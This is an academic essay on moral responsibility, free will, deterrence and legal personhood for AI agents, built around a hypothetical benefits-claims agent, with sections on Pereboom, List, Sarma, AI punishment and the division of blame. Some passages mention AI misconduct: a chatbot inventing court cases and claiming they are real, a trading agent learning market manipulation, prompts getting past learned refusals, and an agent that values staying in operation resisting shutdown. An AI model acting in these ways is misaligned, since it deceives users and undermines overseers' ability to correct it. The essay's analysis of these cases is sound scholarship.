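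Fischer and Ravizza's second requirement is harder to meet. They hold that a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. She learns that her choices affect the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or resent her for them, and bases this view of herself on evidence, such as her parents' reactions. The benefits agent went through nothing like this. The supplier could train it to end every letter with "I take responsibility for this decision", but Fischer and Ravizza require the right kind of evidence partly to exclude views that someone else has implanted.

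Keshet's remarks on commitment support the same conclusion. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. People also contradict themselves, but we can confront the official with her two statements and expect her to withdraw one and to remember next week that she did.

### Pereboom's four cases

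Derk Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), argues that no compatibilist conditions are enough. He describes a man called Plum who kills another, White, for personal advantage. In every version Plum acts on his own desires, nobody forces him, and his reasoning responds to reasons. Only the cause of his reasoning differs:

1. Neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly and make him reason selfishly just before the killing.
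2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and then left him alone.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up normally in a deterministic world, where ordinary causes made him selfish.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, and concludes that Plum is also not responsible in the fourth case, which describes ordinary life if determinism is true.

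Compatibilists have two main replies. They can point to a relevant difference between the cases, for instance that in the first case the mechanism belongs more to the neuroscientists than to Plum. Or they can reason backwards from the fourth case to the first, as Michael McKenna does. If it is an open question whether Plum is responsible in the fourth case, and the cases do not differ in any relevant way, then it is also an open question in the first. Which direction seems more natural depends largely on whether one is more confident that manipulation excuses people or that ordinary adults are responsible, and Pereboom cannot use his argument to settle which is more certain without begging the question.

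Training by a company is much closer to the second case than to the third, though it may sound more like the third because both involve "training". The supplier's training created the agent's dispositions, and the agent's parameters then stayed fixed while it decided claims. The child in the third case already exists when his training begins, with a temperament of his own, and may question his upbringing when he is older. If the supplier altered the agent's internal state in the middle of a decision, that would be closer to the first case.

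Pereboom's neuroscientists chose Plum's selfishness, whereas the supplier chose an objective and a set of past cases and may not have known the agent would be hard on roofers. This difference affects how much to blame the supplier, but it does little to make the agent's dispositions more its own. Pereboom also stipulates that Plum meets the compatibilist conditions, which the benefits agent does not clearly meet. If a future system did meet them, his argument would matter, because a company's deliberate shaping of that system would be the main remaining reason to excuse it.

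### The argument from parity

Some would excuse an agent because training determined its behaviour. The natural reply is that people are also products of genes and learning they did not choose. If unchosen causes removed responsibility, nobody would be responsible for anything, so anyone who holds people responsible cannot excuse a machine on the same ground.

This argument shows that "it was only trained" is not a sufficient reason to deny that a system is responsible, unless one is also prepared to deny that the official is responsible. But it does not show that the agent is responsible. A surgeon and a bicycle both result from causes they did not choose, but only the surgeon can be to blame for a death, because she can understand the risk, weigh it, and answer for her decision. Whether the agent is responsible therefore depends on its abilities rather than its causal history, and its record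 on those abilities is patchy.

An AI agent has a designer, unlike most people, but this usually adds a responsible party without excusing the agent. If a father raises his son to steal for him, and the son grows up able to understand that stealing is wrong, a court may convict them both. The supplier's role in designing the agent is therefore a reason to blame the supplier, whether or not we also blame the agent.

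Galen Strawson and Pereboom accept the other half of the dilemma, that nobody is responsible in a way that would make them deserve to suffer. The supplier could not apply this conclusion only to the agent, because if training excuses the agent, upbringing excuses the engineers, the head and the fraudulent claimant whom the agency wants to prosecute. Much of accountability would still survive, since Pereboom keeps the forms of blame meant to protect people and reform wrongdoers, and the roofer's arrears never depended on blame.

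### Why sampling adds no control

Some people look for freedom in the randomness of many models' outputs. A language model usually draws its next word at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. The benefits agent could decide claims the same way. Before its correction, it gave the roofer a 0.4 probability of a grant, so it could draw a number between 0 and 1 and grant the claim if the number is below 0.4. If two people made identical claims, the chance that one would succeed and the other fail would be 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

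Any control the agent has lies in calculating the 0.4 from the facts of the claim. The random draw doesn't depend on those facts, so if it comes out at 0.7 and the roofer loses, nothing about his injury explains why he lost when the other claimant won. As Keshet puts it, randomness introduces indeterminacy but not authorship. Galen Strawson similarly argues that chance events for which a person is not responsible cannot make her responsible for how she is. Most software doesn't even introduce real indeterminacy, because it computes its "random" numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule.

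The supplier does have some control over sampling, because it can usually set a *temperature*, which divides the log-odds before the draw. At a temperature of 1, the roofer's chance is 40%. At 0.5, his log-odds double from −0.41 to −0.81 and his chance falls to 31%. If the supplier turns sampling off, the agent always takes the more likely option, so the roofer always loses. He can reasonably ask why the setting was chosen, since someone chose it.

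Libertarians face a related difficulty about human choices. If nothing about a person's beliefs and desires settles what she does, her act looks like an accident. List himself, quoted in MacBride's *Choice Paralysis* (2023), says that an act left undetermined in this way would be a "fluke", so the agent must also be able to choose in light of her beliefs and desires.

### List's three conditions

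List proposes the same test for free will in people and machines. The candidate must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that it could take more than one course of action. It must also have causal control, meaning that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. Causal control requires that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and that it would still have acted with the same intention in similar circumstances.

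Alternative possibilities seem to conflict with determinism, and List's answer relies on levels of description. Suppose that four different arrangements of an official's neurons all count as "hesitating over the surgeon's letter", and that two of them lead to a grant and two to a refusal. Only one outcome is possible given the exact arrangement, but both are possible given only that she is hesitating. List holds that this psychological level is the right one for talking about choice. An incompatibilist will object that the psychological description just leaves out the facts that determine the outcome. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List answers that unemployment does not appear in physics either, yet it is real because our best economics needs it. The comparison supports the reality of choices better than it supports their openness, since nobody thinks that unemployment must be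 undetermined to exist.

According to List, a system meets the conditions if we need them to explain what it does. A chess computer and a thermostat fail, because a mechanical description explains their behaviour just as well. A benefits agent that only added up weighted facts would fail too. It would be a better candidate if it noticed a missing scan, wrote to the hospital for it and changed its plan when the hospital did not reply. List does not claim that any existing system has free will.

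Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, goes further and argues that some AI agents have "functional free will". Ethical Psychology's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) reprints the abstract of his paper on agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. His examples are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. He argues that we can explain their behaviour only by supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He does not claim that they are conscious, or that their intentions alter physical chains of causes. List's objection to the label is that it suggests a lesser kind of free will. List thinks there is only one kind, which belongs to agents and not to physics.

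"Only" is a strong word here. Voyager's designers wrote the instructions that prompt its language model to propose the next goal, and those instructions are part of a rival explanation. Martela stipulates Spitenik's abilities, so the example shows what a machine with free will might be like but is not evidence that one exists.

### Free will without blame

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, argues that his conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without moment-to-moment human direction. According to the critique, the free will that matters for responsibility also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values. On this account, that ability takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt, which current systems lack. A further objection in the paper is that treating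 functional autonomy as enough could let developers escape blame by saying that the system decided.

The argument from parity also answers the critique's objection that a goal coded by a developer does not originate in the system, because the official's ultimate goals did not originate in her either. The critique's claim that List rejects emergence conflicts with *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, which describes free will as an emergent phenomenon. The ability to revise one's goals is a more useful addition. The benefits agent cannot conclude that surviving appeal is the wrong aim, whereas an official told to minimise reversals might well conclude that about her own aim and resign.

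The disagreement about consciousness is more fundamental. List treats consciousness as a separate matter, since he thinks a system could choose and control its actions without being conscious. MacBride replies that without experience, nothing fixes what an agent's beliefs and desires are about, so the agent could not choose because it would have no definite options. The critique of List also cites experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only when they presumed that the robots were conscious. Those experiments show how people use the words, but they cannot show that people are right. MacBride's objection is more serious, though it depends on a disputed theory of meaning.

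List calls free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral agency, including the capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly meet his three conditions for free will. A chimpanzee that takes another's food may have had a real choice, but we do not think it deserves blame as a human thief would. So even if the benefits agent met List's conditions, the roofer could not fairly blame it unless it could also understand that refusing him was wrong. Whether training on reward can produce such an understanding of norms is a further question.

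Martela agrees that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility. But Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, which announced his study, says that moral responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself". Nothing in List's conditions implies that responsibility would leave the developer. The supplier chose the reward and the head chose how many refusals a caseworker would read, and neither would have chosen differently if the agent had turned out to have free will.

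## Can an AI system itself follow norms and be held to account?

The roofer could fairly blame the benefits agent only if the agent could treat the wrongness of refusing him as a reason not to refuse. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that training on reward can never give a system this ability. Her preprint is mainly about language models trained with human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a second model learns from these rankings to give each answer a single score, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that score higher.

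### Sarma's argument

Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. "Do not refuse a claim without a medical report" is a rule, and a programmer can code it. "Do not refuse a claim without adequate evidence" is a norm. It covers cases that nobody listed in advance, and following it takes judgement. She holds that anything that follows norms must treat some limits as beyond price, so that no gain can outweigh them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a limit, and to stop because of the limit rather than because stopping earns more. She calls these abilities incommensurability and apophatic responsiveness, and argues that trained systems have neither:

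1. Training on reward needs a single number, so it must put accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else on one scale.
2. On one scale, enough of one thing can outweigh any other. If accuracy adds 100 points to the score, the system will give it up for 101 points' worth of pleasing the user.
3. The trained system always produces the output with the highest score. A forbidden output is only one with a low score, so the system moves on to the next best and never simply stops.
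4. Such a system is therefore an instrument, like a microscope, and can bear no responsibility.

One of Sarma's examples is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it had replied that they were. Sarma thinks the program worked as designed, because it produced the kind of answer that people rate highly.

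She concludes that there is no responsibility gap, because if the machine can bear no responsibility, then its designers, owners and operators bear all of it. This does not follow, because ruling out the machine does not remove the excuses these people may have. Matthias and Sparrow also denied that the machine was responsible, and they saw a gap because the people around it seemed to have good excuses.

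### Does a trained system maximise reward when it runs?

The reward helped to set the benefits agent's weights during training and plays no part once the agent is running. When a new benefits claim arrives, the agent computes a probability without estimating the reward for either decision. The argument that a trained system never simply stops relies on the system pursuing reward while it runs, so it does not apply to this agent.

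The same is true of most language models. Even a model that always takes the most probable next word chooses by probability, not by expected reward. Training makes the two choices match in familiar cases, but they can differ in new ones. Some systems do compare scores as they run, and Sarma's description fits them much better. For example, a supplier could have the agent draft 20 decision letters, score each with a reward model and send the one with the highest score.

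A trained agent can also learn to stop and pass a claim to a caseworker. Sarma regards a learned refusal as just another weighted tendency, and points out that users can often get past it with clever prompts. This shows that learned refusals are unreliable, but not that the model traded a principle for something it valued more. Similarly, an official hasn't given up her principles when a skilled fraudster talks her into paying a false claim.

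### Prohibitions without a price

Engineers do not have to put a prohibition into the reward. They can instead set a constrained problem:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here E[R] is the expected reward, C counts violations, and d is the average number of violations per decision that the designers will tolerate. Suppose C is 1 when the agent decides a claim without using the medical report, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the agent's average reward would be 0.80 if it used every report and 0.95 if it ignored them all.

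If the supplier only subtracts a penalty of 0.10 for each violation, ignoring the reports still scores higher, at 0.85 against 0.80. A penalty of 0.20 reverses the result, but a large enough gain from ignoring the reports would reverse it again. This is the trade that Sarma describes. A constraint with d = 0.05 allows the agent to ignore the report in one claim out of 20. With d = 0 it may never do so, because C cannot be negative and can average zero only if a violation has zero probability. The best permitted policy would then stay the same even if the reward for ignoring reports were a million.

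Sarma anticipates a similar proposal, in which a system ranks its objectives and pursues the second only once it has satisfied the first. She replies that the point at which the system turns to the second objective reveals the rate at which it trades one off against the other. This is right if "satisfied" means "good enough". Under a strict ranking, however, no gain on the second objective can make up for any loss on the first, so there is no such rate.

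A common training method subtracts λ × (C − d) from the reward and raises λ for as long as violations exceed d. Each update uses a single score with a finite penalty, as Sarma says it must. But the penalty keeps rising until it is high enough to prevent violations, which in this example means above 0.15, so it does not represent what the designers think a violation is worth.

The method is also limited by its training cases, and the agent's logistic formula never gives an option a probability of exactly zero. To guarantee that no decision is made without the report, the supplier would have to add a separate check that blocks any such decision. Sarma calls such checks external management and says that the need for them confirms that the optimiser cannot govern itself. Yet her specification defines the stopping mechanism only by what it must do, not by how it is built. This check responds to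 the missing report, whatever the reward, and interrupts the decision. In an appendix, she leaves open whether a system that includes such a component could qualify.

Her distinction between norms and rules is harder to answer. A constraint enforces only what somebody has defined as a violation. The agent could use the surgeon's report while giving it almost no weight, and C would still be 0. If the supplier instead made C count wrongful refusals, setting d = 0 would forbid every refusal that had any chance of being wrong, and the agent would have to pay everyone. So constrained training can produce firm rules, but not the judgement that a norm requires.

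### Does the argument exclude people too?

If optimisation rules out following norms, it might seem to rule out norm-following by human officials too, since natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced more successfully and some neuroscientists describe the brain as minimising a single quantity. Sarma replies that evolution optimised for reproduction but produced creatures that carry out their adaptations without calculating fitness. A company executive may pursue higher earnings but can still stop at a moral limit, even if she doesn't.

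This is a reasonable answer, but it also applies to the agent. Training selected the agent's parameters for reward and produced something that carries out what it learned. If a history of selection does not make the official an optimiser, it does not make the agent one either. Sarma would need evidence that the two now operate differently. She holds that observation can show that the ability to stop is absent but never that it is present. Her signs of its absence are flattery, invented facts and reasons made up afterwards, which are also fairly common among people who work in offices.

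Sarma also requires the alarm that stops the system to work without inference, the way someone pulls a hand away from a hot stove. If the alarm relied on reasoning, she argues, faulty reasoning could disable it, so it would need a second alarm to monitor it, then a third, and so on. This requirement makes her account of norms harder to sustain, because noticing that the evidence is inadequate in an unfamiliar case clearly takes inference. The alarm also doesn't need to be perfect. A separate check that fails for different reasons can catch many errors, which is why agencies have second reviewers.

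Sarma therefore has not shown that learned systems cannot follow norms. Nothing here shows that the benefits agent does follow them, either, since its decisions may respond to the layout of a form as readily as to a legal reason. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires less of an actor than moral responsibility does, so a machine might be partly accountable even if nobody could fairly blame it.

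### Agents that give accounts

Cranefield and Oren propose designing software agents that take part in accountability relations with people and with each other. Such an agent would have to work out when and to whom it owes an account, keep the information it will need, answer questions, and change its conduct afterwards. It could also demand accounts from others. At the benefits office, the second model might ask the agent why it refused a claim that had no scan. If the agent replied that the hospital never sent one, the second model could tell it to suspend such claims and write to the hospital again. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder on tasks for which it may be sanctioned, and they want it to be able to plead mitigating circumstances when it fails.

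This could make the office work better without anyone having to decide whether the agent deserves blame. The proposal is a research agenda, and it leaves open whether the agent's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision.

Acting against the agent will not explain why it refused the roofer's claim, and may destroy evidence. If the supplier retrains the agent and discards the old parameters, or shuts it down without saving a copy, nobody can rerun the claim on the version that refused it. The tribunal should therefore first order the supplier to save a copy.

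### Deterring a machine

An agent can be deterred only if it expects a sanction and changes its plans to avoid it. In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) think that some AI agents do this better than people. In their main example, a profit-maximising trading agent learns to manipulate the market. If no human intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, nobody can be convicted, because the agent itself lacks the moral capacities that guilt requires. Nerantzi and Sartor suggest that lawyers ask how to prevent such conduct instead of whom to blame. They propose a separate system of sanctions for agents that choose actions by expected utility, because these agents would count each sanction as a loss.

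Suppose that manipulation would earn the trading agent 100,000 euros and that regulators detect one case in five. Any sanction above 100,000 ÷ 0.2 = 500,000 euros would make manipulation unprofitable on average. Critics of this reasoning object that people do not calculate so rationally, and that a state should not use people merely as a means of deterring crime. According to Nerantzi and Sartor, neither objection applies to a machine that is built to calculate and has no moral rights.

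The proposal suits an agent that weighs expected results as it runs. A fine would not affect the benefits agent's next decision, because its computation does not include fines. The supplier could add the fine to the reward and retrain the agent, which might well improve its decisions, but then the supplier, not the agent, would have responded to the law. A project on AI crime at the Max Planck Institute also treats AI agents as deterrable but not punishable, and accepts that the only candidates for punishment are the people who fail to build in a mechanism for compliance or who delegate carelessly.

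A threat of shutdown could deter only an agent that valued staying in operation. If the supplier trained it to value this, it would also have a reason to resist a necessary shutdown. A threat to seize assets would work only on an agent that planned around money. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that it is hard to decide what to punish. If a court bans one running copy of a model, its user can start another, but banning the whole model also punishes many copies that did nothing wrong.

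In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch accept that punishing an AI system could deter other developers and express public condemnation, but they reject it because it would require radical changes to the law and could be costly. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

### Danaher's retribution gap

Retribution means punishing people because they deserve it, whether or not the punishment does any good. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and that robots will cause more and more of that harm. Robots lack the capacities that make someone deserve punishment, and their makers will often be too far removed from what the robots did to deserve it either. Many victims will therefore want someone punished when nobody deserves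 it.

As evidence that people want to punish, Danaher notes that all human societies practise punishment and that people in experiments will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. They also tend to match the penalty to how blameworthy the offender is rather than to how well it would deter. He holds that people deserve punishment only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence, which makes his gap wider than a gap in blame. If the head of the benefits office should have hired one more caseworker, she may be to blame for the roofer being refused benefits, but few people would want her imprisoned for it.

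Danaher acknowledges that his argument combines a claim that people want retribution with a claim, common among legal philosophers, that they are right to want it. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the second claim by questioning whether we should trust retributive intuitions. If we should not, no deserved punishment is missing, and the gap is between what angry people want and what they can justly have. That gap could still cause trouble, because they may blame whoever is nearest.

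*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that survey participants wanted to punish automated agents for legal offences but did not believe punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. Participants were also unwilling to grant machines the assets or physical independence that legal punishment would require.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), which is about the public's desire to punish AI, mentions deletion as a counterpart to the death penalty and community work as a counterpart to a fine. It argues that punishing developers and users may not satisfy people the way punishing the AI would. But deleting the benefits agent would not deprive it of anything it is known to care about, and the supplier retrains it anyway. Either deletion or retraining might satisfy the roofer for a while, though the supplier could keep a copy of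 the deleted agent and sell it to another agency.

### Limited personhood and compensation

Compensation is easier to arrange, as Danaher points out. The law can make owners pay even when they are not at fault, make one party pay for what another does, or set up an insurance fund. Retraining the agent or shutting it down would not compensate the roofer. Forfeiture could, but only if the agent had something to forfeit.

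*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI system might itself be held to account. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful, without first settling whether a machine is conscious. A court could then sanction an AI agent that had no right to vote. The paper's model is maritime law, which has long allowed people to sue a ship. If the owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies, a court can arrest the vessel and sell it to pay the claim. One of its examples is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If the agent harms someone, a court could seize its operating funds or halt its software.

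*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation" run by AI agents. It could own property, including computing power, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It is partly meant to give the law a stable target, since software can copy itself, merge and disappear. Krook notes that a court could fine such a corporation into bankruptcy, but thinks the scheme has enough holes that users must remain liable too.

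The main objection to making AI systems legal persons is that companies would use them to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that legal personhood for machines would invite such abuse, and that victims would find it very hard to hold these artificial persons to account. Suppose the supplier turned the benefits agent into a separate legal person with 100,000 euros. If 300 people were each owed 2,000 euros in arrears, the total would be 600,000 euros. Each would receive about 333 euros, and neither the agency nor the supplier would have to pay the rest. If the agency stayed liable as well, the claimants could recover the rest from it.

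The objection is strong when the system has a solvent owner, as at the benefits office. It is weaker in the case that Leibo and colleagues stress, where the owner is dead or cannot be identified, because there is no one to shield. Even then, the comparison with a ship is imperfect. A ship is valuable and there is only one of it, but copies of seized software may still be running elsewhere, so a court would do better to seize money and computing power.

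### Does blaming the machine spare people?

A company might gain some protection without a change in the law if people blamed its machine instead of its staff. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people to judge a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 on average and the user's at 45. The average difference was 0.66 times its standard deviation across participants, which is a moderately large effect.

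A second study, with about 160 people, varied which decisions the user and the AI made. When the user ordered the hacking, the user's blame averaged 86.7 and the AI's 47.4. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's blame averaged 49.7 and the AI's 73.7. We can't conclude from this that the AI's choice excused the user, because the user behaved much worse in the first story. Participants still put considerable blame on the user, averaging 49.4, in a third story where the AI chose both the goal and the means.

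*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a larger shift in a story about a legal decision. Its 300 participants, split into three groups, rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. As the AI's part in the decision grew from low to high, the human's rating fell from 5.56 to 3.87 and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The level of AI involvement accounted for 39% of the variation in the human's ratings and 72% in the AI's. But the stories with more AI involvement also gave the human less authority, so participants may have correctly judged that he had less control. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies in which people who saw a mind in an AI system were more inclined to blame it. Joo warned that others could use AI as a scapegoat.

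Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied where people shift blame when they can no longer assign it to an AI system. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each judging two of four accidental harms. The four included a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. At first, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. In between 27% and 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, participants moved some of that blame to the victim or the user.

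Some of the shift in blame occurs because the shares must still total 100% when the AI is left out. A juror who gave 25% each to the victim, the user, the company and the AI will give the first three about 33% each if she keeps the same proportions. She could instead move the AI's whole share to the company that chose to deploy it. The difference can cost a victim money, because many American states reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If such a rule applied to the roofer, and a juror gave him 33% of the fault for not sending in a second scan, his award would fall by a third.

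## How can responsibility be divided among many people, companies and systems?

Jurors who must assign each party a percentage of the fault, like those in Nguyen and colleagues' study, need a way to decide the percentages. In the benefits office case, many people could share the fault. One engineer at the supplier chose the reward, another assembled the past cases, and a third built the model that scores doubt. The head of the office signed the contract and limited how many files the caseworker reads. Each of these actions was small and fairly defensible, but together they caused the roofer to lose his benefit.

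### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He wanted to judge each official by what she contributed, what she knew and what she could have done differently, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the whole group.

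Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, after mistakes by several people in its design, testing and use. Drawing on her work, Leibo and colleagues worry that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to have any effect.

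Learned systems add more contributors to a decision. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI*, software in older public systems flagged a risk and an official visibly made the decision, whereas newer agents spread the judgement over many design choices. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* gives the example of MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, an answer nobody at City Hall had written. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom the magazine interviewed, expects the problem to get worse when one agent divides a task among thousands of others and no human can easily reconstruct what they did.

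People also disagree about who or what made a decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that allegedly denied care that physicians had approved. The insurer, UnitedHealth, denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision.

As with the ferry at Zeebrugge, several people are usually responsible, and it is hard to say how much responsibility each one bears.

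### How decisive was each act?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure how much each cause mattered:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make an act decisive. An act is decisive if changing it alone would change the outcome. Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

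Suppose a candidate wins 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five of them had switched sides, the score would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

At the benefits office, the roofer is denied benefits if the agent refuses his claim and nobody overturns that decision. The caseworker sees his file if the doubt score is high or if the head has ordered her to read every refusal. The figures then depend on what she would have done with the file.

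| Cause | Caseworker would have overturned the refusal | Caseworker would have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's output | 1 | 1 |
| The low doubt score | 1 | 1/2 |
| The head's limit on files read | 1 | 1/2 |
| The caseworker's attitude to the claim | 0 | 1/2 |

If she would have overturned the refusal, a different output, a high doubt score or a more generous limit would have been enough on its own to get the roofer paid. If she would have confirmed it, a high doubt score would have helped him only if she had also taken a different view, so k is 1. Her responsibility is then 1/2, which seems harsh because she never saw the file.

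The numbers in the first column add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed total. A juror could divide each by 3 to get percentages, but the head's percentage would then fall whenever someone listed another cause, such as the supplier's choice of past cases.

The formula also does not measure how much influence each person has. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers voters who control blocks of votes and may split them. Someone with a single vote can have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 even when another voter controls 1,000 votes, because the single vote would decide the result if the large block split evenly.

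Redundancy also lowers the degree of responsibility. Suppose the agency ran ten different agents and refused any claim that at least one of them rejected. If all ten rejected the roofer's claim, nine would have to change their outputs before the tenth became decisive, so each agent's output would have a degree of responsibility of 1/10. The agency would have made the benefit harder to obtain, but each agent would look less responsible for refusing it. Chockler and Halpern recommend the measure to engineers for a related reason, which is that a low degree for every component means the system can survive the failure of any one of them.

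### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she could have expected her act to carry, given what she believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen in a firing squad know that only one rifle is loaded, but not which. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman believed that every rifle was equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

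The head's degree of blame depends on which harm we ask about. Suppose that a caseworker who read every refusal would catch every mistake, so that the head's limit is decisive for each wrongful refusal. The head knew that 3% of valid claims would be refused. Her degree of blame for the refusal of the roofer's claim is then 0.03 × 1 = 0.03, while her degree of blame for the refusal of at least one valid claim that year is almost exactly 1. Much of the dispute about Matthias's argument was about which of these harms to consider.

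If the head never opened the test report and believed that the agent made no mistakes, her degree of blame, calculated from her actual beliefs, is 0. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may instead consider what someone should have believed, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without learning its well-documented side effects. The formula works with either set of beliefs but does not determine which is appropriate.

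It also leaves out intentions and alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. They write that President Truman was clearly a cause of the deaths at Hiroshima, but that to judge him morally we would also have to consider what else he could have done. Judging the head also takes more than her numbers, which would be the same whether she limited the caseworker's files to pay for a hospital or a new office for herself.

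### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and claim to prove that once AI systems are autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility properly at all. They give every party, human or machine, a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome, and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: a party can have a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
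- Foreseeability bound: a party's share cannot be larger than the probability it could have given to the outcome, knowing what it knew and what it was about to do.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share must reach some minimum, so that responsibility is not split into specks.
- Completeness: the shares must total 1.

These requirements can conflict. Suppose that only the supplier, the head and the caseworker affected an outcome, and that what each could foresee limits their shares of responsibility to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Together they can bear at most 0.8. Assigning the remaining 0.2 to one of them breaks the foreseeability bound, assigning it to an outsider breaks attributability, and leaving it unassigned breaks completeness. The conflict does not involve non-vacuity.

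The theorem is about when this must happen. It requires a feedback loop that contains at least one person and at least one AI system, in which each member's output influences the next and the effects eventually return to the start. Tibebu and Shemtaga write C_min for the smallest such loop and |C_min| for the number of its members. They measure each AI system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how much of what it believes the supervisor's own beliefs do not reveal. The conflict arises, they argue, if even the least autonomous AI system in these loops scores above

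1 − 1/|C_min|

The proof uses outcomes that depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can have a share of the responsibility. If the lowest autonomy score is Λ, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares therefore total at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is above the threshold.

The benefits office as described so far has no such loop, because nothing comes back to the agent before the letter goes out. The supplier could create one by making the agent adjust to the caseworker's corrections as she made them. With three members, the loop would have a threshold of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the agent scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second model scored higher, each member's share could be at most 0.28. The three shares would total at most 0.84, leaving at least 16% of the responsibility unassigned.

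In Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, also invented, a hospital system scores 0.175, well below the same threshold, and a group of trading agents scores 0.621, just below it. At a score of 0.70, a tenth of the responsibility for some of the agents' outcomes would belong to nobody.

### How much does the theorem prove?

The foreseeability bound is much more demanding than it looks, because it caps a person's share of responsibility for a harm at the probability of that harm. A driver who jumps the same red light every night may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on a particular night. When he eventually hits a pedestrian, the bound allows him at most a thousandth of the responsibility, and the pedestrian can hardly be responsible for the rest. The axioms can therefore conflict even without an AI system or a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this conflict below their threshold by assuming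 that the parties' caps total at least 1, but that assumption fails in the driver's case.

The proof also seems to have a gap. The appendix includes a version of the limit on foresight that accounts for how common the outcome is, but the version used for the theorem leaves this out. If the agent refuses 60% of all claims, the caseworker can give a refusal a probability of 0.6 without knowing anything about how the agent works, yet the theorem would still cap her foresight at 0.28.

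The threshold rises with the size of the smallest loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. Adding members to the loop therefore makes responsibility easier to allocate, because each new member adds another allowance of foresight. Thompson's problem of many hands, by contrast, gets worse as more people are involved.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that transparency and audits cannot resolve the conflict while autonomy stays the same. This follows largely from how they define autonomy. An explanation that helps the caseworker understand what the agent believes lowers the agent's autonomy score, so it counts as a reduction in autonomy rather than a success for transparency.

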